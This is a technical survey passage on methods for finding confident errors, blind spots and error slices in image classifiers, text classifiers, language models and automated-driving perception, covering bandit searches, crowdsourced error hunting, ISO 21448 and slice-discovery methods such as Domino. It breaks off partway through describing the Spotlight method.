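# Discovering unknown unknowns and systematic blind spots in learned models

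## What counts as an unknown unknown and a blind spot

A machine-learning model with good average accuracy can still fail on a whole kind of input, even when its confidence is high. Such a failure is surprising because the model's output gives no warning and the engineers had no reason to test for it. Computer scientists study how to find these failures before they do harm, mostly in image classifiers, and safety engineers face the same problem in vehicles that rely on cameras and learned software.

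Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, illustrate the problem with an imagined model that classifies images as cats or dogs. Its training images show only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Nose shape, whiskers and eyes would all help, but colour alone separates the two classes perfectly in these images, so the model may well learn colour and ignore the rest. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

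The confidence is a score between 0 and 1 that the model returns with its label. It is sometimes close to the probability that the label is right. But the model computes the score from the same learned rule as the label, so a flaw in that rule can produce both a wrong label and a high score. For example, a model that has learned "white means cat" can label a white dog a cat with high confidence because the dog fits the rule.

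Errors with low scores are a milder problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues, borrowing their terms from Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, call them known unknowns, meaning that the model is wrong, or may be, and its low score indicates this. A grey animal might get a score near one half, and the operator can pass such cases to a person. Active learning, a common technique for choosing which inputs people should label next, typically selects these cases and would miss the white dog. An unknown unknown is an input on which the model is highly confident and wrong. Exposing one requires an outside source of true labels, called an oracle, which is usually a person, and every query takes time or money.

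To make this exact, the system's designer picks a class c where false alarms are harmful, and a confidence threshold t. The candidates are all inputs that the model labels c with a score above t, and a candidate x is an unknown unknown if the oracle's label o(x) differs from c. A weakness of this definition is that it depends on the designer's choice of t. An error at 0.85 counts as an unknown unknown when t is 0.8 but not when t is 0.9, even though the model and the input are the same.

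A search can do better than checking confident predictions at random. In the white dogs example, one gap in the training data produces the same error on all the white dogs, so a searcher who has found one error can look for more among similar images. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their search procedure, a bandit algorithm, on the assumptions that errors cluster in this way and that the available features are rich enough to tell the failing inputs from the rest. They argue that without such features, no algorithm would do better than blind search.

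For images, the features are usually an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each input, often the activations of its next-to-last layer. Inputs that the network treats as similar lie close together. The second assumption can fail when the embedding comes from the classifier being studied. A network that has learned about noses and whiskers would group the white dogs separately. The colour-bound classifier responds only to colour, so it might well place them among the white cats, and they would not form a separate group in its embedding.

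### Error slices

One white dog in a test set is an anecdote. An engineer wants to know about white dogs in general, and for that researchers use the notion of an error slice. Take a labelled dataset D, write acc(D) for the model's accuracy on all of it, and choose a threshold τ, say ten percentage points. A subset S of D is an error slice if

- the members of S share a property that a person can describe, and
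- acc(S) < acc(D) − τ.

Suppose D holds 10,000 images, of which 200 show white dogs. The model correctly classifies 20 of the white dogs and 9,480 of the other 9,800 images. Its accuracy is 95% overall but 10% on white dogs, so they easily qualify as a blind spot. Accuracy without them would be 96.7%, so including them lowers the overall figure by only 1.7 percentage points.

Published definitions differ in detail. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses expected loss instead of accuracy, and requires the slice to be "as coherent as possible" rather than to have a description. *GH-ESD* (2025), which covers object detection, states the same threshold rule for other measures of error, such as poor overlap between an object's predicted and true positions.

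Neither a shared property nor low accuracy is enough alone to make a set of images a blind spot. White cats share a property, but the model classifies them correctly. Fifty of the 500 errors picked at random have an accuracy of zero, but they may have nothing in common, in which case nobody could say which new images belong with them or what data to collect as a remedy. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) raises this possible lack of a common property as an objection to evaluations that measure only error rate.

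The same paper gives a subtler example, in which a classifier is right on 90% of the images of zebras with people. A method that searches for high error could return only the 10% the classifier got wrong, and a reader would conclude that it always fails on zebras with people. But that description also fits nine times as many images that the classifier gets right, so the analyst has to measure accuracy on everything that fits the description. *Domino* (2022), an early method for finding slices, came with a framework that scores such methods on both underperformance and coherence.

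A blind spot is a kind of input on which a model systematically fails, whereas an error slice is a group of examples in a particular dataset on which the model does badly. Some authors use "blindspot" for the set of images itself, but a slice is only evidence of a blind spot, and a small slice is weak evidence. A model that errs on 5% of inputs purely at random has no blind spots, yet in a group of ten images it will make three or more errors about 1.2% of the time, which puts accuracy on the group at 70% or less. Someone who checks a thousand such groups should expect to find eleven or twelve apparent slices, none of which reflects a blind spot. With groups of a hundred images, chance would practically never push accuracy that low.

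Recent methods try to account for this, though none replaces testing on fresh data. *HiBug2* (2025) reports the number of images in each slice alongside the accuracy, because error patterns in larger slices are more likely to hold on unseen data. *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks slices by how consistent the wrong labels are and how tightly the images cluster, because some slices reflect noise. *GH-ESD* tests whether error rises steadily as images fit a description better, instead of using a hard boundary.

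### Three meanings of "unknown"

So far, "unknown" has meant unknown to the model. In driving safety it more often means unknown to the engineers, and people also use it for whatever is missing from the data. In *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, Madala and Do object to treating all unknowns as the engineers' unknowns, and distinguish between unknowns from the viewpoints of the machine-learning model, the whole vehicle and the engineers. When searching for blind spots, it is more useful to distinguish between what is unknown to the model, what is unknown to the engineers and what is missing from the data, because each calls for a different remedy.

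A failure is unknown to the model when the model is confident and wrong. The driving-safety standard ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), describes an automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The standard's term for the circumstances that set off such a misreading is "triggering condition". If the detector reports the phantom vehicle with a high score, the rest of the system has little reason to discount it. The standard's forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), required designers to consider wrong outputs with high confidence in particular, because a system may ignore low-confidence ones. Engineers know about road signs and have many in their recordings, but the high score is still misleading.

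A factor is any property of a scene that can vary and may affect the model. It is unknown to the engineer when no test varies it. ISO mentions an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out. Engineers are unlikely to write a test for that sign, even if the test fleet has driven past it hundreds of times and images of it are in the archive. The model may still handle the sign correctly. Madala and Do note that a learned model can give correct outputs in cases its engineers never thought of.

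A kind of input is absent from the data when no collected example shows it. Madala and Do describe a vehicle whose makers never trained it for snow because snow is improbable in its region. The vehicle then encounters a snowfall. The makers knew that snow exists and could have put it on a list of test conditions, but they had no pictures of it.

A method may address one of these and not the others. Paying people to check confident predictions on recorded images can expose the sign that the model mistook for a vehicle, but it can't find snow in an archive from a place without snow. Collecting images in snow fills that gap in the data but doesn't add the unusual sign to the test plan. Adding the sign to the plan ensures that it is tested but doesn't make the model's scores any less misleading.

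### Listed factors and the four areas of ISO 21448

Engineers test automated driving with scenarios, which describe how a traffic scene develops over time. The number of possible scenarios is virtually infinite, so engineers describe them with parameters. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) gives an example of a logical scenario, in which a vehicle drives in a city at 20 to 60 km/h and a pedestrian crosses the street at 2 to 6 km/h. Fixing both speeds, for instance at 45 and 3 km/h, produces a concrete scenario that a simulator can run. The scenario parameterization is the list of parameters with their ranges. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines the space of a logical scenario with n parameters as V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ, where each Vᵢ is the range of one parameter. A concrete scenario is a single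 point in that space.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the engineers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The British Standards Institution lists the 2022 edition, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality*, as current and under review. The standard covers hazards from a system that has no fault in the ordinary sense but whose specification or performance is inadequate. Its companion, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, describe the four areas as follows.

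| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| **Unknown** | Area 3 | Area 4 |

Under the 2019 text, engineers aim to shrink Area 2 by improving the function or restricting its use, and to shrink Area 3 as far as an acceptable effort allows. Every hazardous scenario they detect in Area 3 moves into Area 2. Detecting a scenario does not by itself make a vehicle safer, but it lets the engineers address the problem. Since "known" here mostly means known to the engineers, the same failure can be unknown in one vocabulary and known in the other. A confident misreading of a road sign is an unknown unknown in the sense of Lakkaraju and colleagues, and once recorded it is also a known hazardous scenario in the ISO sense. The areas are also more a mental model than a measurement. Birkemeyer and colleagues found no metric in the standard for the size of the hazardous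 set or for how completely a suite of test scenarios covers the world.

One way to address Area 3 is to search the parameter space. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) describes a search that starts at random and looks for parameter values at which the system violates a safety requirement. The researchers built the search space from expert knowledge. DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), a methodological document from the French transport ministry, proposes combining expert lists of driving environments, manoeuvres and events that precede collisions, mainly to reduce the space of unknown scenarios.

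Searches like these can find real surprises, because nobody has tried every combination of the listed values, but they cannot by themselves vary a factor missing from the list. In the example of Birkemeyer and colleagues, every concrete scenario is a pair of speeds. Suppose that the car's detector misses pedestrians under umbrellas. The umbrella is not a coordinate of the space, so the simulator uses the same default in every run. A better search, or a million more runs, would cover the two speeds more finely but would not add an umbrella. It would have to come from an engineer or another source outside the search, such as a recording of a rainy street. There is also no way to certify that the list is complete. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, knew of no method that completely defines an operational design domain, the set of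 conditions in which a driving system is meant to work.

The umbrella can turn up on a real road even if nobody has listed it. This is a good argument for the methods ISO 21448 recommends for unknown scenarios, which include real-world exploration and long-term fleet testing, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). Such driving is expensive, but Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the proposals for reducing it and found none that could fully replace it.

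The label "Area 3" can therefore apply to scenarios built from known factors. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a simulation tool that flags a generated layout as an unknown hazardous scenario when the navigation software violates safety boundaries in it. A given layout may be new to the engineers, but it expresses conditions that somebody had named beforehand, such as occlusion, clutter and narrow passages.

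Work on finding blind spots follows a rough order. Researchers search for mistakes that a model makes with high confidence when true labels are expensive to obtain, group these errors, describe each group in words, and test the descriptions on new data. They then look for inputs missing from their existing data, trace perception errors to unsafe behaviour in vehicles and robots, and estimate how much remains undiscovered. At every step, one can ask whether a method has revealed a factor that no engineer had listed or recovered one that someone had already named.

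## Searching for confident mistakes when true labels are costly

The obvious way to look for confident mistakes is to have people label randomly chosen inputs and compare their labels with the model's. This works when mistakes are common. If a failure affects a share ε of inputs, random sampling needs 1/ε labels on average to find the first case. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives ln(1/η)/ε as the number needed to find at least one case with probability 1 − η. Finding a failure that affects one input in a hundred takes 100 labels on average, and about 300 for a 95% chance of success.

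Many failures that matter are much rarer. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a firm that wants to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, which make up fewer than 0.1% of pages. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages. (The paper prints "95% error rate", but its arithmetic only fits 95% accuracy.) Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 19,980 harmless pages. An inspector would have to read about 20,000 pages on average to find one missed page, and about 60,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

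The firm also cannot wait for the errors to come to light. A bank learns of card fraud when customers complain, but usually nobody reports a hateful page that the filter has passed as harmless. Particular kinds of hate speech are even rarer, such as hatred of dwarves and of data miners, both real cases that Attenberg and colleagues mention.

Uncertainty sampling, the usual strategy in active learning, first selects the predictions with the lowest confidence scores. It finds more errors per label, but nearly all of them are known unknowns. Sampling only from the confident predictions would avoid this, but errors are rare among them. Attenberg and colleagues warn that, with a capable model in production, it may take millions of such samples to reveal one error. A searcher therefore needs some other clue to where the errors lie, such as people's guesses about the model's weak points or the pattern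 of errors already found.

### Paying people to find errors

Attenberg and colleagues built a game, also called Beat the Machine, in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, submitted web addresses they expected the classifier to get wrong. A worker earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each one the classifier misclassified. Trusted judges labelled the pages separately to check whether the classifier was wrong.

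The design took several attempts. In the first version, players waited a few minutes to a few hours for the judges, so they could not tell whether they were playing well. The researchers then showed them the classifier's output immediately. Players responded by looking for easy errors, harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hate speech, which are plentiful because nearly all pages are harmless. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.

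Splitting the game into two tasks helped with both problems. One task asked only for offensive pages that the classifier passed, and the other only for harmless pages that it flagged. The software could then immediately reject a page that the classifier had clearly flagged in the first task or clearly passed in the second. Finally, the researchers tied the payment to the classifier's confidence. An error at close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and an error at 75% earned proportionally less. Players also received a small bonus for pages on which the classifier was right but unsure.

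For comparison, the researchers used stratified sampling, a standard check that divides the range of confidence scores into equal bins and draws the same number of pages from each. It usually finds more errors than uniform sampling because it includes more low-confidence pages. For hate speech, judges found errors in 9% of the stratified sample and 27% of the players' submissions. For a second classifier, for adult content, the figures were 16% and 25%. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had labelled an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence. Most errors in the stratified sample had scores close to the point where the label changes.

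These percentages measure how productive the judges' time was, but they don't account for the players' time. Players saw the classifier's output before deciding whether to submit a page, so they may have discarded many pages first. The 27% also doesn't estimate how often the classifier fails in ordinary use, because players were looking for failures.

Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the players had found oddities or systematic failures. They trained a new model to tell offensive pages from harmless ones using only the pages that players had found, then tested it on held-out pages from the same collection. It did well, and better than a model trained and tested the same way on errors from the stratified sample. Each model did poorly on the other's errors. The researchers concluded that players had found coherent regions that the classifier misjudged and that the usual check had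 not explored.

Part of this result may have another explanation. The old classifier had labelled every offensive page in the test harmless and every harmless page offensive. A new model could therefore score well by learning the old classifier's rule and reversing it, which would be easiest for errors made with high confidence. The test is some evidence that the errors followed a pattern, but that pattern may partly be the old classifier's own rule.

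### A bandit search over partitions

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the search and used people only as the oracle. Their procedure has a budget of B queries to spend on the candidates, the inputs that the model confidently assigns to the harmful class c, and chooses each query in the light of the answers so far. The utility of querying an input x is

u(x) = 1[o(x) ≠ c] − γ · cost(x).

The first term is 1 if x is an unknown unknown, and 0 otherwise. The cost lies between 0 and 1 and is weighted by γ, which the researchers set to 0.2. In their image experiment, every query had a cost of 1, so finding an error added 0.8 and finding a correct prediction subtracted 0.2. For text, the cost rose with length because longer passages take longer to read.

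The researchers expect errors to cluster, so they first divide the candidates into groups whose members have similar features and confidence scores. This step needs no true labels, unlike methods that cluster a model's known errors.

Each group has a short description made of conditions on the features, such as the presence of one word and the absence of another. A standard algorithm for finding frequent patterns generates the possible descriptions. The partitioning procedure adds descriptions one at a time until every candidate belongs to a group, favouring short descriptions whose members are close together in both features and confidence, and far from other groups. Finding the best set of descriptions is intractable, but this greedy procedure comes within a factor of ln N of the best, where N is the number of candidates.

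The groups then become the arms of a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays on slot machines with unknown payouts between trying new machines and returning to good ones. Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm first queries one input from each group. At each later step, it chooses the group with the highest sum of the average utility of its queries so far and a bonus that is larger for groups it has seldom tried. It then draws a random input from that group, asks the oracle for the label and removes the input from the group.

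A group of images, unlike a slot machine, runs out, and each removal changes the share of errors among the images that remain. The algorithm therefore gives older results less weight. It weights each result by the number of images left in the group now, divided by the number left when the result came in. If a group held 40 images then and holds 10 now, the result counts for a quarter. If no images have been removed since, the result counts in full. Standard methods for changing payouts instead reduce the weight of old results at a fixed rate, which the user has to choose.

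For the main experiment, the researchers took 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs and used half for training. From that half they kept only black dogs and cats that were not black, which reproduced the bias in the white-dog example. "Cat" was the class c, the confidence threshold was 0.65, and the budget was 20% of the candidates. They also used three text collections. In two, they removed subgroups from the training data, and in the third they trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews.

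The partitioning concentrated the errors. Their entropy across groups, which is low when a few groups hold most of the errors, was 32–37% lower than when the researchers shuffled the same inputs at random among groups of the same sizes. They scored the bandit by its regret, the shortfall from a policy that always plays the best available arm. It had the lowest regret of the algorithms they compared on the images and on two of the text collections, and a standard discounted bandit did slightly better on the third. On the images, the full procedure also beat random sampling, uncertainty sampling and a search for inputs unlike the training data. Regret ranks the methods but doesn't measure how many errors an engineer would find with a hundred labels.

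One illustration follows three of the image groups: white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The bandit made few queries among the white cats, which the model had seen in training, and many among the brown dogs. It exhausted the small group of chihuahuas early. The search should behave this way, but the researchers had removed the white and brown dogs from the training data themselves. They showed that the procedure can recover a planted failure when the features separate the affected images from the rest.

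### Rewarding variety

Under this utility, the tenth picture of a white chihuahua is worth as much as the first picture of a brown dog. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, argue that a bandit will therefore keep searching near the first errors it finds. They biased the cat-and-dog training set differently, by leaving out black cats, and inspected the first five errors that an optimal bandit policy would return. Most were mackerel tabbies near what looked like a cage, and an engineer learns little from the fourth such picture. Lakkaraju and colleagues had suggested, as an extension, that the value of an error could fall once a searcher has enough examples of its type.

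Bansal and Weld also object that the count ignores how well the errors show the extent of a blind spot, and that it values a freak case as highly as one in a region with many inputs. Their alternative rewards a set of errors for how well it covers the inputs that the model is likely to meet. Write E for the set of errors found, s(x) for the model's confidence on a candidate x, and sim(x, e) for the similarity of x to an error e, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. The coverage utility is

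U(E) = Σₓ s(x) · max sim(x, e),

where the sum runs over all candidates and the maximum over the errors in E. Each candidate counts as explained to the extent that it resembles its nearest known error.

A candidate with confidence 0.9 and similarity 0.80 to a tabby already found contributes 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 to the total. Finding a second tabby with similarity 0.82 to the candidate raises this contribution to 0.738, a gain of only 0.018. If another candidate has the same confidence but its nearest known error has similarity 0.05, finding an error with similarity 0.80 to it adds 0.675.

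The example also shows why the utility has diminishing returns. A new error raises the contribution of x only if it is more similar to x than the best match already in E. As E grows, the best match can improve but never get worse, so adding an error to a larger set never gains more than adding the same error to a subset of that set. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that a greedy algorithm that knew where all the errors were and always added the one with the largest gain would reach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible utility, where e is Euler's number.

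Bansal and Weld's algorithm estimates the probability that each candidate is an error, starting from the model's confidence and updating the estimate for a whole cluster whenever the oracle labels one of its members. It then queries the candidate with the largest expected gain. On four datasets modelled on those of Lakkaraju and colleagues, it achieved on average 60.9% of the utility of the greedy algorithm that is given every error in advance. This ranged from 48% on the photographs, where it measured similarity from raw pixels, to 74% on the Amazon reviews.

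The new algorithm also scored 24–46% higher than the bandit. That margin is weak evidence about which search is better overall, because the scores measured a utility that the bandit was not designed to maximize.

### Errors that the confidence score already predicts

A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match its accuracy. Such a model is right on 80% of the inputs it scores at 0.8, so a searcher who queries 100 of them should expect to find 20 errors. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, argue that such errors may show only that the model is working as expected. At the usual threshold of 0.65, a calibrated model is wrong on 35 of every 100 inputs, and all 35 count as unknown unknowns under the definition.

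They propose comparing the number of errors found with the number that the scores predict:

ratio = (errors found) / Σ (1 − s(x)),

where the sum runs over the inputs queried. With 100 queries at a confidence of 0.8, the denominator is 20. Finding 20 errors gives a ratio of 1, and finding 40 gives a ratio of 2, which means that the model errs twice as often as its scores imply. Small departures from 1 mean little. In this example chance alone typically moves the count by about four, or the ratio by 0.2.

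This is a good objection to counting errors above a threshold, but a ratio of 1 doesn't rule out a blind spot. A model might label 1,000 images "cat" with a confidence of 0.8, when 800 are cats and 200 are white dogs. The model is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, and a random sample of 100 should contain about 20 errors, but all of the errors are white dogs. The ratio for the white dogs alone is 200/40, or 5. An engineer who finds the expected number of errors should still check whether they have something in common, and compute the ratio again for the inputs that share it.

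Maurer and Bennette built a search around overconfidence. It borrows from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. With d(x, e) for the distance between a candidate and an error, and n for the number of candidates, their utility is

W(E) = Σₑ log(1/(1 − s(e))) − (1/n) Σₓ min d(x, e).

The first sum rewards an error more when the model was more confident. If the model were calibrated, a searcher would need 1/(1 − s) queries on average to find an error at confidence s, and the reward is the logarithm of that number. The reward is about 1.05 for an error at confidence 0.65 and about 3 for one at 0.95. The second part subtracts the average distance from a candidate to its nearest known error, which favours errors that are spread out. After each answer, a simple statistical model re-estimates where further errors are likely.

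Maurer and Bennette repeated the searches on 1,000 random samples from each of Bansal and Weld's four datasets, running 100 queries on each sample. Their own search typically had the highest ratio on the Amazon reviews and the photographs, where the models were most overconfident at high scores. On the photographs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit. On the other two text collections, the models were most overconfident just above the threshold, and all the searches, including plain uncertainty sampling, did about equally well.

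Maurer and Bennette also found that uncertainty sampling beat the coverage search on coverage utility itself in all four datasets, whereas Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite. Maurer and Bennette attribute their result to the formula, which weights by the confidence of the surrounding candidates, s(x), and ignores the confidence of the error, s(e). A search can therefore score well by collecting many low-confidence errors that lie near confident predictions. If they are right, a high coverage score is weak evidence that a search has found confident mistakes.

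### Combining people and algorithms

All these algorithms choose from a fixed collection, so they cannot find errors outside it. Players of Beat the Machine could search the whole web, but with little guidance. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, combined the two approaches for text. Their system learns short rules that approximate when the model confidently predicts class c. For film reviews, a rule might be that a review containing "best" but not "bad" gets the label "positive".

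A worker sees a rule and a review that fits it. If the review is negative, the worker has found an unknown unknown. Otherwise, the worker tries to rewrite the review to be negative while still fitting the rule, for example by adding that the best part was the end. A bandit algorithm chooses which rule to show next.

In tests on film reviews, food reviews and text messages, this approach achieved 32–69% more utility than Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit. The new bandit seems to have contributed little, since choosing rules at random worked about as well. The rules helped a great deal on two of the datasets but not on the film reviews, where they were a poor guide to the model's confident predictions. A substantial share of the errors found were texts that workers had rewritten, which were not in the fixed collection. However, a text written to contradict a rule may be unlike the texts the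 model is given in use.

Workers can't easily rewrite a photograph, so in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), Han, Dong and Demartini used people's descriptions of images instead. They trained a classifier on three kinds of object and tested it on six. In one example, it labelled an aeroplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999. For each confident prediction, their algorithm ranks the other images by similarity to the image twice, once using the model's features and once using the nouns in people's captions. It treats the predictions whose rankings disagree most as likely errors. It then adds the most likely errors to the training data with correct labels, retrains the model and repeats.

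Han and colleagues report that retraining improved accuracy and lowered the model's confidence on the remaining errors, turning them into known unknowns. However, the procedure takes considerable labour because every image in the test set needs captions, and writing that a picture shows an aeroplane is practically the same as labelling it. The experiment used an existing dataset with five captions per image.

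CATS4ML, a public challenge run by researchers at Google, asked people to search Open Images, a collection of about nine million images with mostly machine-made labels. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) explain in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* that the organizers wanted unmanipulated photographs that people can interpret reliably and that many models confidently get wrong. Participants submitted image-label pairs and earned points when human raters disagreed with the average score of several models.

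Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, analysed 10,668 distinct image-label pairs submitted by ten people, covering 23 labels such as "bird", "muffin" and "nurse". For 38.5% of the pairs, raters did not reach a two-thirds majority on whether the label applied. At least one of six image classifiers misclassified 72.8% of the remaining 6,564 pairs, and all six misclassified 710 (10.8%). Any disagreement with the human majority counted as an error, whatever the classifier's confidence.

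Raters also chose reasons for the errors from a list that two experts wrote after examining about a fifth of the data. Visual similarity, as when a bat looks like a bird, was the most common reason and applied to 55% of the 710 hardest pairs. An unusual depiction of the object applied to 33%, and a misleading background to 30%. These reasons are broad, so an engineer would still have to work out which unusual depictions cause errors.

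The ambiguous pairs are a problem for every search that relies on an oracle, because the definition of an unknown unknown assumes that each input has one true label o(x). Parrish and colleagues asked one group of raters whether the label was in the image and another group whether a machine's answer was correct. The two wordings led to different outcomes for 35.8% of the pairs, mostly moving them into or out of the ambiguous category. Answers also varied with the raters' location. For one drawing, 92% of the American raters saw a bird, while 86% of the Indian raters were unsure. A search that asks one person for each label would record some of these disagreements as model errors.

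### Searching for errors in language models

Researchers have since adapted the budgeted search to language models, where there is no fixed test set to partition and a program can write new questions. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs for facts that models get wrong. A language model writes questions about a first batch of 40 paragraphs. The search then retrieves paragraphs similar to those that caused many errors, and stops using a paragraph as a starting point if the paragraphs it led to cause few. Across eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the average error rate was 38%, compared with 30% for an earlier automatic method.

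A search that follows similarity can get stuck among near-duplicates, as Bansal and Weld warned about the bandit. In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address this by dividing the budget between questions on topics unlike those already covered and small variations on questions that have already exposed errors. The utility guiding their design is Σₖ min(nₖ, m), where nₖ is the number of errors of kind k and m is a cap. With a cap of five, thirty errors of one kind score 5, while five errors of each of three kinds score 15. Both searches count every wrong answer, whether or not the model was confident in it.

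Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, assume that the true labels are available and instead ask a person whether an example belongs to the same slice as errors already identified. For example, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. One might suspect that the model associates cold places with the north. The search could then propose a question about moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris, to which GPT-5 wrongly answered "South", and a person would judge whether the two mistakes belong together. Each of the person's answers updates a small classifier that estimates which examples are in the slice.

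The researchers tested this on online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, using the internal activations of Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model from Meta, as features. For a slice called "disagree", a small neural network identified which comments belonged with 85.8% accuracy, using 250 of the 12,504 available labels. A simpler linear classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. "Disagree" and "sad" were harder than slices about identity, such as "female" and "christian", which needed only a few hundred labels, perhaps because their comments share distinctive words.

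Uncertainty sampling is a poor way to find confident mistakes, but it worked best here because it used the small classifier's uncertainty about where the slice ends, and labels near that boundary are the most informative. The accuracy figures measure how well the classifier recognizes members of a slice, not how often Llama is wrong about them. When a slice is small, a classifier can score well just by ruling out everything else. People had also defined the slices beforehand, so the experiment shows how few labels a search needs to trace a named group, but not whether it would find one that nobody had named.

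## Grouping a model's errors in an embedding space

An engineer with a labelled test set can find a model's errors by comparing its labels with the true ones. Seeing what the errors have in common is harder. The cat-and-dog model in the earlier example made 500 errors on 10,000 images, 180 of them on white dogs. Someone who looked through all 500 would probably notice the white dogs, but could easily miss a group of 30 errors, or one whose common property is less obvious than colour.

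Slice discovery methods look for such groups automatically. They usually use images held back from training, because a network often makes very few errors on the images it was trained on. Most methods embed the images and look for regions of the embedding space where errors are common. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* breaks their design into three choices: which embedding to use, whether to reduce its dimensionality, and what shape a group may take.

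Each choice limits what a method can find. The embedding may not separate the failing images from the rest. Reducing the number of dimensions generally makes clustering easier, but it may discard the one direction in which a rare group differs from the rest. An algorithm that can find only round groups may split a long, curved one into pieces.

### Domino's mixture model

*Domino* introduced a method of the same name that many later papers use as a baseline or starting point. It embeds photographs with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP places an image close to text that describes it, so images that people would describe differently tend to be far apart. When an embedding has more than a few hundred dimensions, Domino reduces it to 128 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

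CLIP's embeddings don't depend on the model under test, so information about the model's errors has to be added separately. One could append the model's loss on each image to its embedding and then run an ordinary clustering algorithm. The loss is high when the model gives the true label a low probability. The researchers found that this method often failed, probably because one number hardly affects distances that also depend on more than a hundred others.

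Domino instead fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups. Each group j has a Gaussian distribution over embeddings, a distribution over true labels and a distribution over predicted labels. The Gaussian can be wider in some dimensions than in others. Write zᵢ for the embedding of image i, yᵢ for its true label and ŷᵢ for the model's label. The algorithm looks for the groups that maximize

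Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ,

where P(j) is the share of images in group j. It alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each group and refitting the groups to those estimates, a procedure called expectation-maximization.

The weight γ sets how much the labels count relative to the embedding. Suppose the algorithm has formed two groups of equal size, one mostly white dogs that the model misclassifies as cats and the other mostly white cats that it classifies correctly. "Dog" is the true label of 90% of the dog group and 10% of the cat group, and the predicted labels are the same in both. Another misclassified white dog looks so much like a cat that its embedding is 1,000 times as probable under the cat group as under the dog group. Its true label is 9 times as probable under the dog group, and γ is the exponent on that factor. With γ =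 1, the factor stays at 9, which is less than 1,000, so the algorithm puts the dog in the cat group. With γ = 10, it becomes 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, so the algorithm puts the dog in the dog group.

The researchers used γ = 10. They advise lowering it when the groups look incoherent and raising it when the model does not underperform on them.

The starting point also matters. When the researchers started from an ordinary clustering of the embeddings, they got groups that mixed errors with correct predictions. Domino therefore starts each group from one combination of true and predicted label, such as dogs that the model calls cats. It fits 25 groups in all, many of which contain mostly correct predictions, and returns those whose true and predicted labels differ most in distribution:

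Σ꜀ |P(ŷ = c | j) − P(y = c | j)|.

A group in which 90% of the images show dogs and the model labels 90% "cat" scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. A group of correctly labelled white cats scores 0, but so does a group made up half of dogs labelled "cat" and half of cats labelled "dog", even though the model mislabels every image in it. The choice of starting point and the high γ make such a mixed group unlikely, but the score alone would not reveal it.

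A high γ makes the results harder to interpret because it groups images partly by whether the model classified them correctly. A group's accuracy may be low only because similar images that the model classified correctly were put in other groups, as with the zebras with people. The engineer still needs to measure accuracy on all images that fit the group's description.

### Spheres, classes and maps

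d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, made different choices on all three counts. Their method uses the final hidden layer of the model under test, does not reduce its dimensions, and looks for one spherical region at a time instead of dividing up the whole space. An image with embedding xᵢ gets the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0),

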